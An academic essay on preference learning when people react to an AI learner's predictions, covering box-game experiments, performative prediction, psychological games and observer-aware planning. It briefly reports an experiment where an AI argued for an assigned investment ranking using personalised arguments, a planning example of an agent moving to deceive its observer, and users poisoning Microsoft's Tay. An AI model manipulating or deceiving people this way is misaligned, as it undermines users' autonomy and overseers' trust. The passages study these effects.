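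Some of the people who took only box B also seem to have been contrarians. One guessed that the AI would predict a cautious choice and wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." Another described herself as rather risk-averse, assumed that the AI had detected this, and did the opposite of what she thought it had predicted. If they were right about the AI, box B was empty and they earned nothing extra, so their choice makes no sense as a way of earning money. They may have misunderstood the rules or wanted to prove the AI wrong. Someone who trusts the predictor and someone who wants to defy it can make the same choice, so the 43% may include both.

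A learner that ignored the predictor would misread all of these people. Suppose it applies the noisily rational rule, with β = 1, to those who had no prior interaction with the system. When a random generator filled the box, 15.3% gave up the dollar, so the learner infers that taking both boxes is worth 1.7 points more than taking only box B. When the AI supposedly filled it, 45% gave up the dollar, so the learner infers an advantage of only 0.2 points. It would conclude that the AI group barely cares about a dollar, although those who gave it up hoped to get three.

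People also respond to predictions made by humans. In the written scenarios, 36.6% gave up the sure gain when a human expert made the prediction, significantly more than the 26.7% who did so for an AI. Some participants explained that they did not trust AI or thought a human should decide.

In the last study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B, and for the other half, that they would take both. The share who took only box B stayed steady in the first group and fell in the second, where box B was always empty. But 30.6% of the second group took only box B in the fifth round, so some people kept leaving the dollar after seeing the AI get them wrong. That share was twice the 15.3% who left the dollar with the random generator in the earlier study. The comparison is imperfect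 because the people with the random generator played only once and couldn't learn from earlier rounds.

The AI's accuracy, averaged over both groups, rose from 50.7% to 59.2% during those five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of the rise came from people who kept finding box B empty and learned to take the dollar as well, as the AI had predicted. But someone who checked only how often the predictions came true could easily conclude that the AI was learning to predict people better.

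### Following what the machine displays

The people in the box experiments had to guess what the AI had predicted, but recommender systems often display their predictions, for example as the number of stars a user will probably give a film. Cosley and colleagues reported in 2003, and Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013, that users shift their own ratings towards the predicted ratings they see. This is the opposite of defiance, but the users' tastes may not have changed. A viewer who sees a prediction of four stars may enjoy the film more, or she may be undecided between three and four and choose four because of the prediction. If the system then learns from her rating, it is learning partly from its own prediction.

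Advice that draws on personal information can also change people's decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. They chose companies for which several rankings were reasonable, and assigned the AI a ranking to argue for regardless of what the participant had said. For some participants, the AI adapted how it spoke to their personality. For others, it adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values, while keeping the same evidence and recommendation. Some participants received both kinds of personalisation and some neither.

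Adapting the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Adapting the manner of speaking had no reliable effect on the rankings. People who received adapted arguments felt more influenced, but this did not lead them to resist the AI. They also did not rate it as detectably more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable.

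In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved furthest towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This seems to conflict with Fitzsimons and Lehmann's finding that students went against an expert who contradicted them. The pattern arises partly because someone who already agrees with the AI can't move any closer. The form of the advice may also matter. The magazine in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's study gave only a verdict, while the AI discussed the companies and gave reasons, and a reason may leave people feeling freer than an instruction does.

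It is hard to tell whether the personalised arguments changed what people wanted or only drew their attention to something they already cared about. Someone who wants a safe retirement may rank a stable company higher once the AI has connected it with retirement, without any change in her underlying values. Either way, her new preference is for a company, so it isn't self-referential. We also shouldn't expect the same effect everywhere. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political messages tailored to people's profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones.

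### Teaching the machine

People who know that a machine will learn from their choices have a reason to consider what it will learn. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down within 16 hours. The users' messages were poor evidence of how they normally talked, because they wrote them to see what Tay would become.

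Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied a more admirable form of the same behaviour in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

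In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected significantly more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the 103 who heard nothing about training. The two groups accepted fair offers equally often. Whether an offer came from the AI or a person also made no significant difference, so people were not simply harsher towards machines.

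People training the AI may have rejected more unfair offers to get a better deal for themselves in the later session, where the bonuses would be three times as large. The second experiment therefore included people who knew that only others would encounter the AI they were training. These people also rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people wanted the AI to be fair and not only to pay them more.

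Fairness cost participants little, however, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening, so the average cost was less than a cent. Participants training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam during each round as a reminder, and some may have behaved better because they felt watched.

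This behaviour is mainly aimed at the learner. As in the paperclips and staples example, a person accepts a slightly worse result now to influence what a machine will do later. Nothing suggests that she dislikes having the machine learn from her, or that she values a $2 offer less than before. A learner that interpreted the extra rejections as if no machine were learning from them would overestimate how much she minds unfair offers in ordinary life. But if the aim were to learn how an AI should divide money, those rejections might be the most useful part of the record, because she made them with that question in mind. Deliberate teaching helped IRL algorithms in the earlier experiments by Ho and colleagues, where the person's lesson and her own goal were the same.

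People who change their behaviour to teach an AI may keep the change after the teaching ends. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool reported five experiments with the ultimatum game. They invited people back for another session, this time telling them that nobody would use their responses to train an AI. People who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. They could no longer be teaching, and the researchers think they had formed a habit. Perhaps some had also come to care more about fairness. Either way, a learner can't recover people's original behaviour simply by telling them that it has stopped learning from them.

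### Being observed while deciding

A person can also object to a machine that is collecting information but has not yet predicted or learned anything. Zwebner and Schrift examined this in eight studies, published in 2020 as *On My Own*. They distinguished between observing someone while she is still deciding and observing her final choice.

Students in one study received a $1 bill, which they could keep or spend at a table of small products costing 10 cents each. An actor posing as the next participant waited nearby. In one version, he stood by the table and watched the student decide. In the others, he stood by the table with his back turned, or waited beside the experimenter, where he could see only the final purchase. Students were more likely to keep the whole dollar when he watched them decide. Because he was waiting in every version, hurrying for the next person can't by itself explain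 the difference.

In another study, expecting to be watched was enough to change people's choices. Participants entered a raffle for a T-shirt and could choose either one with the university's standard logo or one they designed themselves. More of them chose the standard shirt when they knew a research assistant would watch them design their own. A learner observing people in these studies might conclude that they like standard shirts, or that they prefer a dollar to ten small products, when they were actually choosing whatever let them finish deciding sooner.

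Zwebner and Schrift attribute this to a threat to people's sense of autonomy. People felt exposed to outside influence while they were deciding, even if the observer would never learn what they chose. They minded live observation more than a recording that someone would examine later, although a recording can reveal just as much. This suggests that people object to the observer's presence during the decision and not only to the information the observer gains. Their objection is a preference about how the learner finds out what someone wants, so it is self-referential even if the learner never announces a conclusion.

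The observers in these two studies were people, but Zwebner and Schrift found the same pattern with online platforms. People disliked a platform more, and were less interested in using it, when it tracked how they made up their minds than when it tracked only their final decisions. This doesn't show that they would choose differently on such a platform. In the experiment on image concerns described earlier, participants did use AI recommendations differently, but they were worried about what a human would think. INSEAD Knowledge conjectures that companies can reasonably learn from past purchases but should leave searches and price comparisons alone.

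When a machine's judgement has consequences, people have further reasons to change their behaviour. In one of Naito and Shirado's scenarios, a job applicant has finished her interviews with a company, XYZ, that makes offers only to candidates who, according to its AI, will not interview elsewhere. XYZ has already made its decision, and the applicant must now accept or decline an interview with an equally attractive company, ABC. One participant declined so as not to jeopardise the offer from XYZ, because its AI could predict which candidates would interview elsewhere. This is evidential reasoning, and it doesn't require any feelings about the AI. Another participant wouldn't want to work for a company that made hiring decisions in this way. XYZ's use of the AI had changed that person's preferences by making the job itself less attractive. Someone who thinks like this has good reason to accept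 the interview with ABC, as does an applicant who gives the AI no thought.

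## Can a reward function represent a preference about the learner?

Some people in these experiments seem to have liked an option less because a machine had predicted it. A reward function that covers only the world outside the learner can't represent this preference. Adding the learner's announcements or beliefs to the state solves the problem in many cases, but it has a drawback.

### Tea when told coffee

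Omar is a purer contrarian than Ana. He makes tea whenever the loudspeaker says "You will choose coffee" and coffee whenever it says "You will choose tea". Suppose the loudspeaker makes each announcement on 50 of 100 mornings. Anyone who knew Omar's rule and heard the announcement could predict his drink every morning.

Now suppose the learner fits a reward function over drinks, using the noisily rational rule with β = 1. Only the difference d between the rewards for coffee and tea affects the predictions, and the model gives coffee the same probability every morning. We can measure the fit by the log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what Omar actually did. A perfect model has a log loss of zero. Since Omar made each drink 50 times, the log loss is

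$$L(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{d}} = \ln\big(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}\big)$$

The loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693. If the learner assumes that either drink is worth one point more than the other, the loss rises to 0.813. The best reward function over drinks therefore assigns each drink a probability of one half every morning, even though the man never chooses at random.

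Observing more mornings of the same kind wouldn't help, and changing β only rescales d. Any planner that doesn't use the announcement must give coffee the same probability q every morning, so its loss, −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q), is never below 0.693. A planner that uses the announcement can fit Omar's choices, but only by modeling his defiance as a bias.

If the announcements are unbalanced, the learner reaches a misleading conclusion that reflects only how often it made each announcement. Suppose the loudspeaker announces "coffee" on 80 mornings and "tea" on 20. Omar drinks 80 cups of tea, and the learner infers that tea is worth 1.39 points more to him than coffee. If the proportions are reversed, it infers that coffee is worth 1.39 points more.

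### Adding the announcement to the state

The state in this model left out the announcement, which is what Omar reacts to. The remedy is an *augmented state*, a description of the world enlarged to include the learner's beliefs or announcements. If m is the morning's announcement, the reward function becomes R(s, a, m). Four numbers are enough for Omar:

| Omar's drink | Reward after "You will choose coffee" | Reward after "You will choose tea" |
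|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Tea | 1 | 0 |

These numbers reduce the log loss to 0.313 with β = 1 and to 0.007 with β = 5. With a planner that always picks the better option, they predict every cup correctly, so the loss is zero. The same method fits Ana's choices if coffee is given one reward in silence and a lower one after an announcement.

The mathematics of IRL stays the same because, by the time Omar reaches for a cup, the announcement is a past event like any other, and he cannot change it.

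Someone who cares about what the learner privately believes needs a reward function R(s, a, b), where b is the learner's belief. Planning researchers already use rewards of this kind, usually to make robots easier for people to understand. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) describes an agent whose reward depends on the state, its action and what an observer believes about its goals. In one example, the agent is heading for one of two places in a maze and takes a detour so that the observer can tell which. The agent is rewarded for the observer's belief itself, unlike in the paperclip example.

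*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends this to an agent that wants to be predictable. At each step the observer bets on the action it thinks most likely. The agent's reward is 0 if the bet succeeds and −1 if it fails. Reversing the sign gives a contrarian, whose reward is 1 when the bet fails. If the learner silently bets on coffee, the contrarian's reward is 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, as in Omar's table. This would describe the man who orders tea to falsify a guess in a sealed envelope, provided he can work out the guess.

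### Whose belief, and what shape of reward?

A separate line of work lets the reward depend on the acting agent's own beliefs. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to infer it from observations. If b(s) is the probability that the agent gives to state s, its expected reward for action a is

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$$

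This formula is linear in b, so uncertainty can't be good or bad in itself. Suppose Ana has recorded a football match and enjoys the suspense of not knowing who won. Knowing that her team won and knowing that it lost are each worth 0 to her, while thinking that both are equally likely is worth 1. The formula can't represent this, because it assigns the even chance the average of the values of the two certainties, which is 0.

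Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, therefore let ρ be any function of the belief itself, linear or not. They had in mind tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to know something rather than to bring it about. They prove that if ρ is convex, so is the value function over beliefs, which allows standard algorithms to work with small changes. Convex rewards tend to be highest near certainty, so they suit someone who wants to find things out, but Ana's pleasure in suspense has the opposite shape. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) covers both shapes, provided the reward changes at most in proportion to the change in belief. Its examples include a reward for keeping the belief as close to uniform as possible.

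These models can represent a wish for suspense but not a wish for privacy, because a person who wants privacy cares about the learner's uncertainty, not her own. Miura and Zilberstein's model can represent a wish for privacy because its reward can be any function of the observer's belief, including one that is highest when the observer is most uncertain.

### What the expressivity theorems rule out

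Several theorems show that reward functions can't express everything someone might want, but most of them concern difficulties other than representing a preference about the learner.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no reward function over states and actions can express certain tasks. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. We can translate it into the kitchen. Suppose Nadia wants the loudspeaker's announcements to make a difference to what she drinks, but doesn't care what difference. Always obeying and always defying are equally good to her, and always having coffee and always having tea are equally bad. If the loudspeaker makes each announcement on half the mornings whatever she does, the value of each policy per morning is half the sum of two rewards:

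| Policy | Reward after "coffee" | Reward after "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | R(coffee, "coffee") | R(tea, "tea") |
| Always defy | R(tea, "coffee") | R(coffee, "tea") |
| Always coffee | R(coffee, "coffee") | R(coffee, "tea") |
| Always tea | R(tea, "coffee") | R(tea, "tea") |

The first two rows contain the same four rewards as the last two, so the two pairs have the same total. Obeying and defying therefore can't both be worth more than always having coffee and always having tea, whatever numbers the learner chooses. Adding today's announcement to the state isn't enough to represent Nadia's preference.

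Her preference is unusual, however, and the theorem doesn't apply to Omar's. He wants to follow one particular policy, which is to defy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always picks the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward function. Omar's policy meets this condition once the state includes the announcement.

Adding information to the state also solves Nadia's problem. The learner could record what she drank the last time it made the other announcement, and give her a point whenever today's drink is different. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which are reward functions with a memory, can express the same ranking of policies in an environment where an ordinary reward function can't. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*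 (2022) points out, the limits that Abel and colleagues found apply to reward functions that use the same states as the original problem. These limits mean that a learner's description of the world may be too small, but they don't show that every description would fail.

One of Skalse and Abate's results is about trading off several rewards against each other, and another is about aversion to risk. Someone can defy a learner without making such trade-offs or being averse to risk.

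Their third result does matter here. It concerns *modal* tasks, in which the reward depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what happens. Their example is the instruction to always remain able to return to the start. They write such a reward as R(s, a, τ), where τ is the transition function, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward, but that no ordinary reward function does so in every environment unless the dependence on τ makes no real difference to the ranking.

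Suppose Ana is happy with coffee if she could have had tea, but would rather go without than accept coffee from a learner that has locked the kettle away. One ordinary reward function can describe her when the kettle is usable and another when it is locked away, but neither works in both kitchens. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for some of the tasks they studied. An ordinary reward function can express such a task in each of several environments separately, but no single function can express it in all of them.

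### A reward that belongs to one learner

This limit is serious because people infer reward functions largely to use them in new situations. If a learner only needed to copy Ana in the same kitchen, it could record how often she chose each drink. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does.

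Suppose Ana moves to an office where the coffee machine never fails. The learner knows that coffee is worth 4 to her and tea 2, so at β = 1 it can predict that she will choose coffee on 88% of mornings. It can do this without having seen her in the office because the move changed the machine but not her rewards.

Suppose the office also has its own assistant, which displays "You will choose coffee" on a screen. The learner's enlarged reward function contains a penalty of two points for hearing those words from the loudspeaker at home. If Ana dislikes the screen just as much, coffee is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and she will choose it half the time. If she doesn't mind the screen, she will still choose it on 88% of mornings. The learner can't determine from the home data which prediction is right. Adding the speaker's identity to the state doesn't help, since the learner has no observations of Ana with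 the new assistant.

Existing results on transfer assume that a person's reward function stays the same across environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof from 2022 that observing her in several suitably different environments can be enough to predict her behavior in another, even if the learner can't determine her reward function exactly. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) has the learner create the environments itself, for example by laying out a series of mazes for a person to walk through. Each policy the learner adopts gives the person a different decision problem with the same true reward, so her responses provide new evidence about that reward. If she also cares about how the learner behaves, each new policy may change the reward that the learner is trying to measure.

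The learner could look for a more general rule that would transfer, such as "Ana loses two points whenever any machine tells her what she will do". But the learner would be assuming that she objects to machines in general rather than to this loudspeaker, its voice or the person who installed it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In IRL, the learner has a belief about the person's reward function. If that reward function itself depends on the learner's belief, another difficulty is saying what the belief is about.

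We can build up the reward function in levels. Let r be Ana's reward function over drinks and b₁ the learner's belief about r. Suppose Ana dislikes being transparent to the learner, so her full reward, R₁, depends on both the drink and b₁. The learner doesn't know how strong this dislike is, so it needs a second belief, b₂, about R₁. Perhaps Ana would also prefer the learner not to know how strong her dislike is. Her reward then depends on b₂ as well, and the learner needs a third belief about that larger reward. This need not stop at any level, although a modeller can decide to ignore everything above the first or second.

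Miura and Zilberstein avoid the hierarchy by making five assumptions. The observer never acts. The agent knows exactly how the observer forms its beliefs. The observer sees every state and action, and the agent also sees the state. The agent's reward depends on the observer only through the observer's beliefs. A learner that makes announcements or prepares coffee violates the first assumption, and the second may fail too, because Ana may have little idea how the learner forms its beliefs. Without these assumptions, Miura and Zilberstein would need a more general and much harder to solve model, in which each party reasons about the other's reasoning to some chosen depth.

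Even the simpler problem of finding the best plan for an agent with a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. On some of Miura and Zilberstein's small test problems, an exact method found no solution within limits of one hour and two gigabytes of memory, though an approximate method produced useful plans. A learner doing IRL would have to solve such a problem for each reward function it considered.

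The observer in most of their examples is the standard Bayesian learner from IRL, which assumes that the agent is noisily rational and cares only about reaching a goal in the world. This assumption is wrong because the agent also cares about what the observer believes. Lepers and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's behaviour will probably not match any of the types the observer considers. Miura and Zilberstein give an example of deception in which an agent that wants X goes towards Y to mislead its observer. An observer that knows about the trick may conclude from the same movement that the agent wants X. These models can therefore describe a person who cares what a naive learner thinks of her, but the naive learner can't discover that she cares.

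### The taxi driver's expectations

Economists have a framework for people whose wants depend on beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, introduce it with a woman who takes a taxi from an airport in a foreign country. She feels guilty if she gives the driver less than he expects. If she has M in her wallet and tips t, and he expects τ, her utility is

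$$u = (M - t) - \theta \cdot \max\{\tau - t,\; 0\}$$

The first part is the money she keeps. The second is her guilt, which grows with the shortfall between what the driver expected and what he got. The parameter θ measures how sensitive she is to guilt.

Suppose she has $20, the driver expects $5 and θ is 2. A tip of $5 gives her a utility of 15. If she tips $4, she keeps a dollar more but loses two points to guilt, which leaves 14. Tipping $6 also leaves 14, because tipping more than he expects only costs her money. Her best tip is exactly what he expects, and this is true whenever θ is greater than 1. With θ at 0.5, she would do better to tip nothing and accept the guilt.

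A $3 tip is worth 17 to her if the driver expected $3 and 13 if he expected $5. The driver receives the same $3 either way, and he need not say anything. In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends only on how the game turns out. In a *psychological game*, it may also depend on the players' beliefs, which the play itself helps to determine. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989, but they let a player's utility depend only on her own beliefs from before play began. Modeling a person who cares what a learner thinks requires a broader definition, because the belief is the learner's and may change every morning. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Dynamic psychological games* (2009) lets utility depend on updated beliefs, other players' beliefs, players' plans and the infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

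Adding τ to the state works if something outside the woman's control fixes τ, such as a notice in the taxi that says tips are usually $5. But suppose the driver has driven her many times and has learned how she tips. If she always gives $5, he expects $5, and $5 is her best tip. If she always gives nothing, he expects nothing, and she feels no guilt about giving nothing. Her own rule for tipping helps determine τ, so the learner can't treat τ as a fact settled before she adopted the rule.

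In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016) distinguish preferences that a Bayesian game can represent from those it can't. Bayesian games are a standard model in which players may be uncertain about facts that affect their utility. In one example, a teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question that he can't answer. A correct guess is worth 5 to him and passing is worth −2. A wrong guess is worth −5 if his classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if she does, because of the embarrassment. Guessing has an expected value of 0 in the first case and −5 in the second, so he should guess only if she doesn't know the answer. His preference depends on her beliefs, but a Bayesian game can represent it because the correct answer is already part of the state.

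Bjorndahl and colleagues then consider a player who wants to do something his opponent doesn't expect. A Bayesian game can't represent this preference because it depends on the opponent's belief about his strategy, and the states in such a game don't include strategies. They solve this by giving each player an intended strategy, which others can have beliefs about, as well as an actual one. They also find that some of the resulting games have no equilibrium, so there may be no plan that a player would want to follow once others expect it.

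The same boundary applies to a learner. If Ana minds that the learner knows her fixed taste in drinks, its belief is about something already settled, so an augmented state can represent her preference. A psychological game becomes necessary when her beliefs depend on the learner's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Suppose it serves her coffee this Friday after four days of tea. She expected this if she knows that it always serves coffee on Fridays, but not if she knows that it picks each day's drink at random. The week's events are the same in both cases, but someone who likes surprises will enjoy the coffee more in the second.

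We can see the difference in how one calculates the value of a policy π. Let h stand for a complete history of events:

$$V_{\text{ordinary}}(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, u(h) \qquad\quad V_{\text{psychological}}(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, u\big(h, b(\pi)\big)$$

In an ordinary decision problem, each history has a fixed value, and the policy affects only how likely each history is. In the second formula, b(π) stands for the beliefs of someone who knows the policy, so changing the policy also changes each history's value. The usual methods for finding a good policy rely on those values staying fixed.

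Utility can even depend on what someone learns after the last choice. Battigalli and Dufwenberg discuss a model of fashion in which each person prefers some brightness of clothing between 0 and 2, but also wants others to think her taste is close to 1. If nobody can discover anyone's true taste, everyone may wear 1, because others assume that anyone who doesn't has extreme taste. If everyone will learn each other's tastes later anyway, conforming gains nothing and each person wears what she likes. So information that arrives after the final move can change behavior in this model, though it never affects a prediction in ordinary game theory. Someone who cares about a learner's opinion might likewise behave differently if she knew the learner would later read her diary.

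### Could a reward over whole histories represent anything?

A defender of reward functions could object that the reward need not depend only on the present state. If it can depend on everything that has happened so far, then for any behaviour there is a reward function that fits. After each history, it gives one point for whatever the person does next and nothing for the alternatives.

The objection is correct about behaviour, but a reward function that can fit any behaviour gives the learner no predictions. Suppose there are three possible messages each morning, "coffee", "tea" and silence, and two possible drinks. That makes six possible mornings, and about 60 million (6¹⁰) possible histories after ten days. Omar lives through one of them. Without further assumptions, the learner can't infer from that history what he would do in the others, or even what he will do next, because each new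 morning follows a history that has never occurred before. Araya-López and colleagues reject putting the whole history into the state because of this combinatorial explosion, and Abel and colleagues doubt that a learner could reasonably learn such rewards. Omar's table works because it assumes that only today's message matters.

Skalse and Abate give another reason why a reward function should do more than fit one policy. In a complex environment, a system will rarely find the best policy, so its reward function also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A reward function that gives Omar a point for each thing he actually did scores all his alternatives on a given morning as equally bad. A learner can't infer from it whether he would prefer silence to a wrong prediction, or how much good coffee he would give up to prove the loudspeaker wrong.

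Even a complete history may leave out what the person cares about. A record of everything said and paid during the taxi ride doesn't include the driver's expectation, which the passenger's utility depends on. The defender can add beliefs to the history, but if those beliefs depend on the policy that the reward function is supposed to evaluate, the result is still a psychological game.

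## Can a learner predict someone who reacts to the prediction?

Omar always makes the drink that the loudspeaker hasn't named, so neither announcement can be correct. The learner can still predict him correctly every morning if it doesn't announce its actual prediction. For example, it can announce coffee and predict tea.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never forecast the economy, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it was about (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Responding to this worry in 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect what happens, from public ones, which may.

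A learner may reveal its predictions by acting on them. If Ana comes downstairs to a fresh pot of coffee, she knows what the learner expected her to want. So it matters whether a prediction can be a *fixed point*, meaning that it stays correct after the person reacts to it. No prediction is a fixed point for Omar if the learner must name a drink, but there is one for many people if the learner can announce a probability instead.

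### Why continuity matters

Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. They concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

Let p be the announced chance that someone will choose coffee, and R(p) the chance that she chooses it after hearing the announcement. A forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers forecasts of many quantities at once, but school calculus is enough for a single number between 0 and 1. Because R(p) is a probability, the gap R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If the gap changes continuously, it must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

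Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side. The line must touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. Omar's line has a break if he treats any announced chance above one half as a prediction of coffee and anything else as a prediction of tea. Then R(p) is 1 up to p = ½ and 0 above it, so the gap jumps from ½ to about −½ and is never zero.

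The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that elections can have the same kind of break. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965), he imagines supporters who desert a candidate as soon as a poll shows her winning. Suppose 54% of voters would support her without a poll, but 8% of the electorate would desert. Every forecast is then wrong, because she gets 46% if the poll shows her winning and 54% if it doesn't. A correct forecast exists only if the deserters are fewer than her margin above 50%, here four points. If 3% would desert, for example, a forecast of 51% comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's broader objection, made in 1995, that the 1954 proofs rarely apply because continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour.

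Scriven also thought that a person could falsify a forecast of probabilities as easily as a definite one. If the forecast is that she will do something r% of the time, she can do it (100 − r)% of the time. But that rule is continuous, so at least one forecast must come true, in this case 50%. To falsify every forecast, she needs a rule with a jump in it, like Omar's.

Under the noisily rational rule, even a person who strongly dislikes being predicted changes her choice probabilities smoothly as the forecast changes, so a correct forecast always exists. This guarantee depends on the assumption that her choices are noisy. If she instead switches abruptly when the forecast probability crosses one half, no forecast is correct, however well a smooth curve fits her past choices.

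### A correct forecast for Ana

Suppose the loudspeaker now announces percentages to Ana, and each drink loses two points multiplied by its announced chance. Coffee is worth 3 − 2p to her and tea 2 − 2(1 − p). "You will choose coffee" is the case p = 1, which leaves coffee worth 1 and tea 2, as before. More generally, let u be the advantage of coffee in silence and c the number of points a drink loses when the learner announces it as certain. With β = 1, the chance that she chooses coffee is

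$$R(p) = \sigma\big(u + c(1-2p)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Ana has u = 1 and c = 2, so R(p) = σ(3 − 4p). The fixed point is about 0.624. If the loudspeaker announces a 62.4% chance of coffee, coffee still has an advantage of about 0.505 points, and she has coffee on 62.4% of mornings.

Suppose a learner fits an ordinary reward function over drinks to those mornings. It infers that coffee is worth 0.505 points more to her than tea, but the true difference is 1. The inferred difference is roughly u/(1 + c/2), so the learner correctly infers which drink she prefers but understates how much she prefers it, and the error grows with her dislike of being predicted. If the loudspeaker breaks, the learner will expect her to have coffee on 62% of mornings, but she will have it on 73%.

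Until then, nothing in the record reveals the mistake, because the forecasts keep coming true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since the data a model produces at a fixed point never contradict it.

To find the correct forecast, the learner also has to know how Ana reacts. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) makes this criticism of Grunberg and Modigliani. Their forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast, and each degree of belief has a different correct forecast. The correct figure would be 66% if Ana took the announcements half as seriously (c = 1) and 58% if she took them twice as seriously (c = 4). *On the Predictability of Economic Events* (Jordan, 1980) found a further limit in a model of markets under uncertainty, which applies unless the public prediction is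 based on a very narrow class of data.

### Refitting after each reaction

A learner that doesn't know R can try to reach the fixed point by trial and error. It announces a forecast, observes how often Ana has coffee, announces that frequency as its next forecast, and repeats. Suppose it starts with the 73% it observed before announcing anything, and waits long enough each time to measure the frequency accurately.

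| Learner | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, uses only the latest mornings | 73% | 52% | 72% | 53% | 70% | 55% |
| c = 4, uses only the latest mornings | 73% | 30% | 93% | 8% | 99% | 5% |
| c = 4, uses all mornings since the announcements began | 73% | 30% | 62% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The slope of R at the fixed point explains the difference between the first two rows. It is −2c·p(1 − p), which is about −0.94 when c = 2. Near the fixed point, each refit therefore flips the sign of the error and shrinks its size by about 6%. The forecasts converge to 62% but take more than 30 refits to come within one percentage point.

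When c = 4, the slope at the fixed point (0.583) is about −1.94, so each refit nearly doubles a small error. The forecasts end up alternating indefinitely between about 5% and 99%, and each time she does almost the opposite of the announced forecast. Although her actual taste never changes, the learner infers after one round that coffee is worth 4.6 points more to her than tea, and after the next that tea is worth 2.9 points more than coffee.

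Machine learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues founded the study of such predictions with *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data produces the same model.

Their main theorem, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates, guarantees that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ how curved the loss is, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data (not the β of noisy rationality). If the learner minimises the squared error of its forecast for Ana, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of R, which is c/2. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence whenever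 c is below 2. Ana's c is 2, so the theorem doesn't cover her, but retraining still converges. With u = 1, retraining stops converging once c passes about 2.1.

In the last row of the table, the learner averages over all the mornings since the announcements began. Its forecast reaches 58% on the fourth attempt, even though c is 4. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a wider range of reactions than retraining on the latest round alone.

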